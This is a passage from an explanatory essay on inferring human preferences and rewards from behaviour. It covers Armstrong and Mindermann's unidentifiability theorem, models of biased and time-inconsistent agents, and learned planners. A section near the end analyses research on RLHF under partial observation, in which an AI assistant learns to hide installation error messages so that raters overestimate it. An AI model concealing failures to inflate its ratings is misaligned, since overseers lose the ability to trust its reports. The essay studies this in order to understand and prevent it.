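So far the observer has known how the woman chooses. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe what happens when he is wrong about this. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed will conclude that she wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe in it, want its side effects, or have picked up the wrong bottle, and each explanation suggests a different desire. If someone keeps resetting her passwords because she forgets them, an observer who doesn't account for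 forgetting will infer that she likes resetting them.

These mistakes come from too much charity about beliefs. An interpreter who followed the principle of humanity would ask whether the first person could have known that the café was closed, and would probably get her desire right. But this requires knowing a good deal about people, and the standard algorithms have no way to incorporate that knowledge.

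The observer may also be wrong about what the person can do. If he thinks she had an option she didn't have, he will infer that she wanted to avoid it. Before he can infer anything, somebody has to decide which movements count as actions. In one of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a pilot who is attacked hits back by reflex, and it is unclear whether the blow reveals anything about his values. Software that sorts video into actions will either count the blow as an action or not, without anyone having argued for that choice.

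Steinhardt and Evans also give a numerical example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, finishing brings a reward R, and waiting makes the reward very slightly smaller. Someone acting optimally would therefore start on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last possible day, as people do. Steinhardt and Evans ran an algorithm that assumed noisy rationality and tried to infer R. After six days of waiting, it assigned a high probability to Alice not caring enough about the task to do it. When she finally did the work, the estimate of R rose only to about where it had been before any observations, because the algorithm now attributed the whole sequence to noise. A second algorithm, which allowed that Alice might give extra weight to the present, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

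More data of the same kind may not expose such an error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. An observer who thinks she loves boring work predicts her correctly 99% of the time. One who understands her goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it may well do worse. If the observer chooses between the two accounts by how accurately they predict her behavior, he will pick the one that is badly wrong about what she wants.

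*Human irrationality* (2021) uses simulations to compare observers who know a person's actual bias with observers who assume the person is noisily rational. Assuming noisy rationality makes the inferred rewards much worse, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving task with a short-sighted driver. An observer who knows the type of bias but is wrong about its strength often does much better than one who assumes noisy rationality. In the driving task, even an observer who assumes the wrong kind of short-sightedness does better than one who assumes none.

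Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give a more general reason for hope in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. If these conditions hold, improving the model lowers the maximum possible error in the reward, so research on how people actually choose will make reward inference more reliable.

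Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, doubt that the conditions usually hold. Hong and colleagues assume that one reward function fits the data best, when there are normally many. They also measure the distance between two reward functions by the differences between the rewards they assign, which can misrepresent how much the preferences differ. If one function assigns 0.01 to the café and 0 to home, and another does the reverse, the two are very close by this measure even though they represent opposite preferences. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a function that is far from the original by the same measure but leaves the preferences unchanged.

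Skalse and Abate measure error in the inferred reward with a distance that is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They then ask which departures from the assumed planner keep this error below a given limit. A few do. For example, if the woman's β is 2 and the observer thinks it is 1, he doubles all her rewards but still ranks every policy correctly. In general, however, they conclude that very mild mistakes about the planner can lead to very large errors in the reward.

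Suppose a woman is equally likely to spend or not spend a tedious day, with a disutility of 1, on a form that will bring her a refund in 50 days. If she discounts each day by a factor of 0.99, the refund is worth 1/0.99⁵⁰ to her, or about 1.7. An observer who thinks the factor is 0.95 will calculate 1/0.95⁵⁰, or about 13. If a robot could get her the refund today at a disutility of 5, it should do so by the observer's estimate but not by hers.

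In the other case, she chooses tea over coffee 51 times in 100, but two of those choices are due only to the tea being nearer. Without that effect she would choose coffee slightly more often, so the observer wrongly infers that she prefers tea. This mistake may matter to her, because the near-even split implies that she is almost indifferent only under some assumptions about β. If she chooses her drinks very carelessly, a strong preference could also produce a split of 51 to 49.

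The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible, because Skalse and Abate ask what the observer can guarantee, whereas the simulations test a few biases. Real people might err in ways that do little damage. This is only a hope for now, because nobody has a complete account of how people err, and Skalse and Abate think it unrealistic to expect a model of human behaviour entirely free of error. They continued this work in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

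The most useful of these findings for building a value learner is probably that assuming the right type of bias often suffices. But the simulated observers were told the type, whereas an observer of real people has to discover it. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the observer cannot do this from human behaviour alone.

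## The proof that behaviour cannot separate reward from rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer every advantage except knowledge of the planner. He knows how the woman's surroundings respond to anything she does, and he knows her whole policy, so he can already predict her in every situation and would learn nothing by watching her for longer. He is looking for a planner p and a reward function R that together produce the policy:

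p(R) = policy

To keep the mathematics simple, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the person being observed always does the same thing in the same state and that every reward lies between −1 and 1.

Amin and Singh showed in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that well-chosen environments can remove much of the uncertainty about someone's reward function if she chooses optimally. These environments may not help when the observer doesn't know how well she chooses, because each one only adds more behaviour that an unknown planner could have produced.

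### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with the umbrella woman's policy, even one that rewards only wet socks. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and so produces her policy whatever reward function it is given. An observer can learn little more about the planner than about the reward, because her behaviour rules out only planners that could not produce her policy from any reward function.

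The proof is easy because a planner determines what an agent would do given any desires, while an observer sees only what she does with the desires she has. Inferring both the planner and the desires from her behaviour is like seeing 9 on a calculator and trying to work out both the number entered and the key pressed next. It could have been 3 and the squaring key, or 81 and the square root key.

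*Human irrationality* shows that a systematically irrational person can reveal more about her reward than a perfectly rational one if the observer models her irrationality correctly, so irrationality is not in itself the obstacle to inferring reward.

### What ignorance of the reward could cost

A robot must now bring her coffee or tea, with no information about which she prefers. If it brings coffee when coffee is worth −1 to her and tea is worth 1, its regret is 2, the worst possible. Bringing tea risks the same regret. If it tosses a coin, she gets 0 on average whichever drink she prefers, so its expected regret is 1. No other strategy has a lower worst-case regret.

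In general, a machine that cannot rule out any reward function risks at least half of the worst possible regret. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* by pairing each reward function with its mirror image, in which good and bad change places. For any reward function R, let M be the highest total reward the machine could get, m the lowest, and V the total that its policy gets. Its regret under R is M − V. Under −R, the highest total is −m and the policy gets −V, so its regret is V − m. Adding the two gives

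(M − V) + (V − m) = M − m

so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. If we pick the R for which M − m is largest, then M − m is the worst regret that any policy could have.

Everitt and colleagues were writing about machines with a faulty reward signal, such as a house robot that registers the maximum reward in the shower because water has short-circuited its sensor. If any fault is possible, the robot has no more reason to trust the signal it gets for baking cakes than the one it gets in the shower. Similarly, behaviour cannot reveal the reward if the planner is unknown. The machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper in 2018 and published its three reviews. One reviewer complained that the draft presented this theorem as original, and the final version credits Everitt and colleagues.

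Armstrong and Mindermann do not find these results surprising, since the results allow every planner, however absurd. Their main contribution is to ask what happens when the observer prefers simple explanations.

### Three simple readings of a cup of coffee

A planner that turns a preference for wet socks into sensible umbrella use seems contrived, so an observer might hope that Occam's razor will exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but printing the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly takes a program about as long as the list itself.

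Reduce the woman's life to one state with two actions, in which she chooses coffee over tea. Armstrong and Mindermann's method gives three *degenerate* pairs that fit this choice:

| Reading | Planner | Reward for coffee | Reward for tea | What a robot maximising this reward brings her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Chooses coffee whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy | Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Coffee |
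| Anti-greedy | Chooses the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |

The greedy reading looks odd when we apply it to the umbrella mornings, though it looks sensible when there is only one choice to explain. The reward is 1 for taking the umbrella when the trouble is below 3, 1 for leaving it at home otherwise, and 0 for anything else. On this reading she does not mind getting wet or carrying things. She only wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake, whereas on the anti-greedy reading she makes one every time.

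All three pairs are simple because we can build them from the policy with a few extra lines of code. The indifferent planner is just the policy, paired with a reward of zero. The greedy reward function runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches, and the greedy planner is a short loop that finds the action with the largest reward. No compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function gives us the policy. Suppose the shortest compatible pair takes a million bits, and the code to run it and build a degenerate pair from the result takes another 200. Then each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits.

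Another construction works for every pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

so if a planner and a reward function fit the woman's behaviour, their negatives fit it too. This is the perverse reading of the umbrella woman in general form. It costs only two minus signs, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes the same problem in practice. A program that learns the planner and the reward together cannot tell a maximiser of one reward from a minimiser of its negative, so its designers have to keep the planner close to optimal.

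Consider a program that stores −1 for coffee and 0 for tea and picks the drink with the smaller number. It describes a woman who picks the drink she likes less if the numbers are rewards, and the drink she likes more if they are costs. We cannot use the program's length to choose between these descriptions, because the program is the same in both cases.

### What counts as a short program

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single character 0 stands for the true account of the woman and every other account takes a billion characters. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, but that number depends on the two languages and can be arbitrarily large.

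Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their claims to "reasonable" languages. They list the steps their constructions need, such as running a planner on a reward function, turning a policy into a reward for following it, and negating both parts of a pair. A language is reasonable if turning any compatible pair into a degenerate or reversed one adds at most c bits, for some small number c. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, and every reversed pair is within c bits of its original.

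How small c has to be is a matter of judgement. The NeurIPS reviewer who recognised the regret theorem asked for an upper limit, because the number of programs that count as "among the simplest" grows exponentially with c. The final version requires only that c seem intuitively low enough. Ordinary programming languages probably make these steps short, since they all have loops and minus signs.

An observer could also penalise programs that run slowly. To evaluate the greedy reward, the planner has to run the whole policy once for each available action, which is slow if there are many. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that combine a program's length with its running time. The indifferent pair does well on both because it takes hardly longer to run than the policy. The greedy and anti-greedy pairs do well only if the planner can read the reward function's code, detect that it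 is a wrapper around the policy, and run the policy once. This is a bit of a trick, but the problem remains if even one degenerate pair does well.

Requiring the reward function or the planner to be simple does not help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the other two pairs have very simple planners. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the two parts should be about equally complex. That would exclude all three pairs, but a pair could still meet the requirement by using the indifferent construction in some states and the greedy construction in the rest.

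### What remains a conjecture

These proofs leave open whether Occam's razor picks the right answer. Under a standard simplicity prior, every extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less probable. The shortest way to specify the woman's behaviour might be to specify what she really wants and how she really thinks. Each degenerate pair could then be just the true account plus a wrapper, and an observer who preferred the shortest description would find the truth.

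Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture instead that any reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They call their arguments mostly qualitative, because a precise definition of "reasonable" would nearly solve the problem.

One argument for the conjecture is that human bias is complicated. In an experiment cited as evidence, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An account of someone's planner has to include the size of this effect for each product and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that a reasonable pair is complex, but the conjecture requires the pair to be much more complex than the woman's policy, which is itself complex because it comes from a human brain.

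They also argue that a reasonable pair contains information that is not in the policy. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which choices were rational in the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common preferences violate expected utility theory, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can change what people say about their own values. An account of the woman would therefore reflect who produced it and when. But this may not add much complexity. If there were a thousand reasonable accounts, all easy to construct from her policy, picking one would take only about ten bits.

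Their last argument is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences and have not found one. They acknowledge that this is evidence but not proof. It is fairly weak evidence, because nobody has found the shortest program for human behaviour either, and we would need both to make the comparison.

The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that the draft had assumed the crucial step, that the extra information remains complex once the policy is known. The reviewer raised the score in response to the rebuttal, and the final version presents the claim as a conjecture. Another reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people. That is a fair criticism of the conjecture, but the theorems do not need experiments.

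*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) disputes one of the ideas behind the conjecture, that human values are irreducibly complex. Someone who values a flu vaccination usually values it because she wants to avoid flu, so an observer can derive many of her values from a few basic ones. If this is right, her reward function may be much shorter than a list of everything she cares about. However, the derivation assumes that she values the means to her ends, which is an assumption about her rationality.

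The conjecture is plausible, but the case for it is much weaker than the proofs. Sign reversal is more troubling because it doesn't depend on the conjecture. If reversing a pair adds five bits to its description, a simplicity prior favours the original by only 32 to 1, and in another description language it might favour the reversed pair. Observing more behaviour cannot improve these odds, since both pairs predict the same behaviour.

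### When identical predictions matter

A similar argument seems to apply to physics. A physicist could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and add laws that do nothing. This description could be only slightly longer than the shortest one, because it can use the shortest one to generate the history. Physicists still find simplicity useful because they expect the true theory to be even shorter than this description. One could hope that the true account of the woman's desires is also shorter than the alternatives.

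This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the proofs alone refute Occam's razor. But physicists can also vary the initial conditions in an experiment and observe the results under the same laws, while nobody can make the woman love wet socks without changing her planner and then watch what she does.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out another difference between theories of preferences and theories of physics. No evidence could favour general relativity over a theory on which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as relativity predicts, but an engineer can use either because both give the same answers. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but the choice between them affects what a machine does for that person, as it did with the household robot and the umbrella. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone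 who drinks coffee every morning and never takes heroin. A machine might conclude that she would rather not drink coffee but cannot wake up without it, and help her to cut down. It might equally conclude that she wants heroin, since she would probably enjoy it if she tried it, and that avoiding it is her mistake.

### Whether other evidence would help

Armstrong (2020) argues in *Learning human preferences* that the theorem still applies if we ask her about her coffee drinking or read what psychologists have written about caffeine, because speaking and writing are also behaviour. If she says, "I wish I drank less coffee", the indifferent planner accounts for the remark as one more thing she does, and the greedy reward function gives her a point for saying it. Adding Wikipedia, every psychology paper and the policies of all other people does not change this. People would interpret her remark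 using what they already know about wishes, lies and small talk, but a machine that starts from nothing lacks that knowledge.

Armstrong thinks a machine might still be able to learn preferences. On his optimistic view, a few labelled examples would be enough to get started. If the machine were told, for example, that the effect of the social security numbers is a bias and that people are at least weakly rational, it could work out roughly what a preference is and then use the literature as evidence. On his pessimistic view, preferences and biases share so much of the brain's machinery that a few examples will not separate them. He thinks being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very close to having a taste for something, so a machine might sort the labelled cases correctly and go badly wrong on others.

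A reply to Armstrong's post suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. People often favour the present more in their actions than in their considered opinions, so the difference may reveal a bias. This comparison would give the machine better evidence than actions alone, but the machine would still have to assume that a person's preferences are the same when she acts as when she gives her opinion, and that she does not approve of things merely because they sound respectable. Examining her brain would raise a similar question about which parts of it represent her desires.

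The theorem is therefore less damaging than it sounds, because it concerns an observer who prefers simpler explanations but assumes nothing else about how people think. Even a modest assumption can help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a *no-regret learner*, someone whose average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero as she gains experience. In general, an observer can learn from her behaviour only which action she prefers in each state. This is enough to rule out the anti-greedy reading of the coffee drinker, but not to show how much she likes tea. To estimate her whole reward function, the observer needs a stronger assumption, such as noisy rationality.

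### Hume's gap and the assumptions people share

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of a problem that the Scottish philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume observed that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that concern only what is. They take behaviour to be the "is" and the reward function to be the "ought". In terms of probability, an observer who wants to know how well a reward function explains a policy has to calculate

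P(policy | R) = sum, over all planners p, of P(policy | R, p) × P(p)

He cannot do so until he has decided how probable each planner is, and the policy does not tell him that.

The comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is helpful but not exact. If a woman wants coffee, that is a fact about her, so inferring her desires from her behaviour goes from one "is" to another. Davidson and Lewis addressed this inference without appealing to Hume. An "ought" enters when the observer calls some of her choices mistakes, or when a machine treats her reward function as what it should promote. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) places the gap there, between what people choose and what they ought to choose. He argues that assuming people have a utility function merely moves the gap, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. Armstrong and Mindermann could agree, since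 they want researchers to state such commitments openly and make as few as possible.

People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they have not learned from observation.

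The words "beyond a preference for simplicity" depend on the conjecture, because if the reasonable account of a person were also the shortest, people might find it by looking for short accounts. The rest of the inference is stronger. A child can learn a lot about other people from her parents' explanations, but only if she already assumes that her parents are trying to tell her something, which is a view about what they want. Agreement does not make these shared assumptions true, wherever they come from. People who all overlook the same bias in themselves will also overlook it in one another, so they will agree on the same mistake.

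## Systems that infer mistakes and false beliefs along with goals

People can often tell what someone wants despite that person's mistakes, so a programmer could try giving a machine the assumptions that people use. The machine would consider a limited range of planners, including some that err in familiar ways, and infer the planner and the reward function together. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule this out, because it allows every planner, whereas a limited range can leave out the degenerate ones. Whether the machine infers people's goals correctly then depends on which planners the range includes.

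### Doughnuts and food trucks

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that allows for false beliefs and for *time inconsistency*, which is making plans and later abandoning them. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow. *Hyperbolic discounting* produces such reversals. It divides the utility of an outcome d steps away by 1 + k × d, where k measures impatience.

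In their main example, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and eats there instead. Suppose k is 1, and she values a doughnut at 5 and a meal at the café at 10. At the start, the shop is six steps away and the café eight, so the discounted value of the doughnut is 5/7 (about 0.7) and that of the café meal is 10/9 (about 1.1), and she heads for the café. At the door of the shop, the café is two steps away. The doughnut's value is now 5 and the meal's is 10/3 (about 3.3), so she chooses the doughnut. Evans and colleagues call such a planner *naive*, because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change.

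Beth has the same tastes but is *sophisticated*, meaning that she does foresee it. She takes a longer, ten-step route that avoids the shop. At the start, the café is then worth 10/11 (about 0.9) to her. This is more than the 0.7 she would get from the short route, which she knows would end in a doughnut. It is also slightly more than the 5/6 (about 0.8) she would get by going straight to another branch of the doughnut shop, five steps from the start.

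The program describes a person by her beliefs about which places are open, her utilities, her type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), her impatience and her noise. It starts with a uniform prior over a limited range for each of these and applies Bayes' theorem:

P(person | route) ∝ P(route | person) × P(person)

If the program assumes that Alice has accurate beliefs, it infers that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because otherwise she would have gone to the nearer branch. But she can't like it so much more that she could have walked past the shop.

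When the program isn't given the person's beliefs, it finds other explanations. Alice may not have known that the nearer branch was open. Beth may have wanted noodles and walked the long way to a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain one route or the other in their own words, and the program's three most probable kinds of explanation were also the three that people gave most often. Both the program and the people favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The program did so because temptation explains the route only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

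In their last test, someone ate doughnuts on two days and took the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, and 27 of 50 people agreed. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café as an error. Because people split almost evenly, the test mainly shows that the case is ambiguous, though the results do support the claim that people don't simply count choices. The first program's 0.59 also depends on its prior, and rises if the prior makes very noisy behaviour less probable.

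The program also depends on an assumption about which of Alice's preferences to count. It treats her utilities before discounting as her real preferences, which favours what she wanted when she set out over what she wanted at the shop door. Most people would probably agree with this for doughnuts, but they might not for someone who always plans to spend Sunday at the office and always ends up at the beach.

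*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) studies how people infer someone's beliefs and desires from a short walk. In a simple animation, a hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spaces for them. He can see the Korean truck in the near space, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck.

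The model that Baker and colleagues compared with these judgements assumes that the student notices whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs correctly, and plans with noisy rationality and a small penalty for each step. It then infers his beliefs and desires from his walk. As in the umbrella case, more than one combination fits, since he might take the same walk for what he thinks is a good chance of a slightly better lunch or a small chance of a much better one. The model starts with roughly uniform priors over beliefs and desires and averages over all the combinations that fit, so its definite answer comes partly from those priors.

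Sixteen people rated the student's beliefs and desires in the first experiment. Across 73 scenes, the model's answers had a correlation with people's average ratings of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version in which the student always knows where the trucks are, as standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes, the correlation was 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Mistakes about what someone believes therefore also make inferences about what he wants less accurate. A simple rule based on which way the student moved did about as well as the full model on beliefs, at 0.77, but worse on desires, at 0.62. In a second experiment, 176 people inferred the locations of three food carts from the path someone walked. The full model's correlation was again 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the simple rule.

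This is strong evidence about how people interpret others, at least when they watch someone walk to lunch. It doesn't show that their interpretations are correct, because the student was a triangle moving along a path that the experimenters had designed. The experimenters also made 78 scenes for the first experiment and left out five in which no rational student would have behaved as this one did, but an observer of real people cannot leave out irrational behavior.

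Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect too much rationality of each other outside simple settings like this one. They think this could explain why experiments in which people violate expected utility theory seem so surprising. If they are right, a machine that matched human judgements perfectly would be too charitable in the same situations as people are. Evans and colleagues also used human judgement as their standard, and they said that finding an alternative was a priority for later work.

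### Learning the planner from examples

A system that allows for only a fixed list of errors can infer the wrong goal when a person makes an error that isn't on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer who allows only for impatience might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and a machine that acted on this conclusion might delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

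The paper tests whether a neural network can learn the planner from data instead. The network takes a maze and a set of rewards and produces a policy. A program can adjust the planner inside the network, the rewards, or both, until the policy matches what a person does. To make this feasible, the paper assumes the person plans the same way in similar mazes. To exclude the perverse reading, it also assumes either that the observer already knows the person's rewards in some of the mazes or that the person is close to optimal.

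The experiments used simulated people in 14-by-14 mazes with rewards on seven squares. One person planned optimally, and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each also had a noisy counterpart. In the version with known rewards, the network learned the planner from 7,000 mazes and then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the near-optimal version, it first learned to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit behavior in 8,000 mazes.

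The score was the reward someone would get by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the most she could get. The network scored higher when it learned the person's planner, averaging 89.5% with known rewards and 86.4% with the near-optimal start, compared with 79.7% when it instead assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect rationality.

However, the network did not plan very well. For the optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1%, about ten points more than either learned planner. The paper concludes that approximate planning loses much more than learning people's biases gains, but this depends on the kind of person observed. For nearly all the simulated people without noise, the exact planner beat the learned ones even when it was wrong about the person's bias. For a person who was merely noisy, its score fell to 8.7%, while both learned planners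 scored about 91%.

The most instructive result came from removing the near-optimal start. These are the scores for the optimal person, with the last column showing how often each method predicted her move after the walls had changed:

| Method | Share of the possible reward | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
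| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The methods' ranking by how well they inferred her reward is the exact reverse of their ranking by how well they predicted her moves. High accuracy is difficult because several moves are often equally good, but that doesn't explain why the program that had learned almost nothing about her reward predicted her best. That program had no preference for sensible planners, so it could use any pair of planner and reward that fit her behaviour. A designer who chose among these methods by testing their predictions would have picked the one that learned least about her reward.

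Both ways around the problem bring in outside knowledge. The first assumes that a person is nearly optimal, which is charity about her reasoning. The second assumes that her rewards in 7,000 mazes are known, so someone must already have found them out. The paper justifies this second assumption on the grounds that we have strong prior opinions about what people want. We do have such opinions about lunch, and probably about deadlines, but Davidson's and Lewis's interpreters had to defend opinions of this kind.

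The assumption that an agent uses one planner for many tasks may be harder to satisfy outside a simulation. The paper calls this assumption strong, because people have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. The umbrella woman could be careful about the weather and bad at meeting deadlines, and an observer who learned her planner from one would then misjudge her on the other.

*Human irrationality* gives an example of how an error can help an observer who knows about it. A person must choose whether to risk falling into a hole for one of two rewards. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger one, so the observer can tell which she prefers.

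### Raters who see only part of the work

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, raters compare examples of an AI system's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and further training makes the system score highly on that function. The raters' choices are evidence of what they want only if we know what they think they are looking at. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when raters see only part of what the system did.

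In one example, an AI assistant installs software and a rater reads the log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about a program, either the assistant never tried to install it, or it tried, failed and hid the error.

Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Let a successful installation be worth 10, a failed one −4 and no attempt 0, and let hiding errors cost 1 because faults become harder to trace. Half of all attempts succeed. An ordinary attempt is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−4) = 3 on average, and one with errors hidden is worth 2. The rater takes a success message at face value and scores it 10. If she thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of concealing a failure, she scores silence at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. An attempt with errors hidden then seems to be worth

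½ × 10 + ½ × (−0.5) = 4.75

which beats the ordinary attempt's 3, so training will favour hiding the errors. If she thought the chance was 90%, hiding them would seem to be worth only 2.75. The switch comes at 80%.

Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for cases where a system scores better by making raters overestimate it more. Their definition doesn't require intent. The opposite failure, *overjustification*, occurs when the system gives up real value so that raters underestimate it less. In their example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the rater is too suspicious of silence, so the assistant learns to print a long report that she would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole hour with her adviser going over last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

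They prove that at least one of the two must occur if training goes wrong in this way. The proof requires that the same behaviour always produces the same log. Write O for the average amount by which raters overestimate a policy and U for the average amount by which they underestimate it, so that

apparent value − true value = O − U

Suppose training produces a policy that is worse than the best policy but looks better to the raters. Its apparent value is higher and its true value is lower, so the gap between the two is larger than for the best policy, and so is O − U. Either O is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or U is lower, which is overjustification.

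A system can correct for some of a rater's mistakes by modelling what she believes. If she mistook a silent log for a harmless one, the system can interpret her approval as approval of harmless behaviour. But Lang and colleagues show that this may not be enough, even with unlimited feedback and a perfect model of her beliefs. Suppose that she sees a success message and thinks it equally likely that the assistant did or did not hide errors. The message is worth 9.5 to her if she values hiding errors at 9 and not hiding them at 10, but also if she values them at 19 and 0. Her feedback is the same in both cases, although on the second set of values the assistant should hide errors whenever it can.

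They call what remains the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the values of outcomes that some reward function could produce and that averages out to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she sees. Unlike potential shaping, the freedom described in the café example, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. In the overlong report example it happens to be zero, so the rater's feedback is enough to work out what she wants.

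Lang and colleagues tested the remedy on four variants of the two installation tasks, with a simulated rater. Standard training failed in all four. Taking her beliefs into account led to the best policy in three, though they attribute one of these successes to luck, because ambiguity remained. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough mistake about her beliefs causes only a small mistake about her values. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's results about mistaken planners. However, the size of the error also depends on how much her beliefs differ between outcomes, so it can still be large if they differ very little.

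Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose that raters think in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, because no rater has a probability for every sequence of events inside a computer. In an early experiment they describe, raters watching a video sometimes thought that a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of it. A machine with an accurate model of this belief could count their approval in favour of grasping the ball rather than hovering in front of it.

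Their model defines the true value of a behaviour by multiplying the strength of each feature by how much the rater likes that feature, then adding the results. Her feedback is the same sum, calculated from the strengths she *believes* the features have. Suppose she rates computer programs and cares whether they work and are secure. She gives 10 to a program she believes works and is secure, and 4 to one she believes works but is insecure. So working is worth 4 to her and security 6. If the machine knows that the program she rated 10 was actually insecure, it can correct the value to 4.

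Now suppose she believes that every working program is secure. She will rate them all 10, and the machine cannot determine whether working is worth 4 and security 6, or working 10 and security 0. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of everything the machine could do are weighted sums of the features she believes she has seen. She can be wrong about every program as long as her beliefs vary enough and the machine has an accurate model of them.

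This moves the problem from her values to her beliefs and concepts, which the machine must already know. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial model always fits, with a single feature called "goodness" that the rater perceives more or less accurately. To use it, the machine would have to know how good everything is, which is what it was trying to learn. The method helps only when the features are easier to know than the values, as with whether code works. Whether a reply is considerate probably doesn't qualify, since a machine that could recognise this reliably would already know a good deal about what people value.

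Lang and Forré show that another list of features can replace the rater's own if it can represent all the values and feedback that hers can. They propose building one with foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. Researchers have found simple translations from the internal workings of such systems into concepts that people recognise, so these systems might already contain something close to a rater's features. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary. It also needs a way to predict which features the rater believes are present, because a system can represent insecure code accurately without representing her failure to notice it.

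### Unlocked buildings

A person may also leave out part of the situation when she plans. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bicycle lane. An observer who assumes this person knows what a bicycle lane is might conclude that she wants to be hit by a bicycle.

They call a person's simplified picture of a situation her *construal*, and represent it as a set of beliefs about where each action leads. The observer then looks for the pair of reward function and construal that best explains what she does. They give an upper limit on how much worse a machine's plans could be if it ignored her construal:

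γ × largest reward × mismatch / (1 − γ)²

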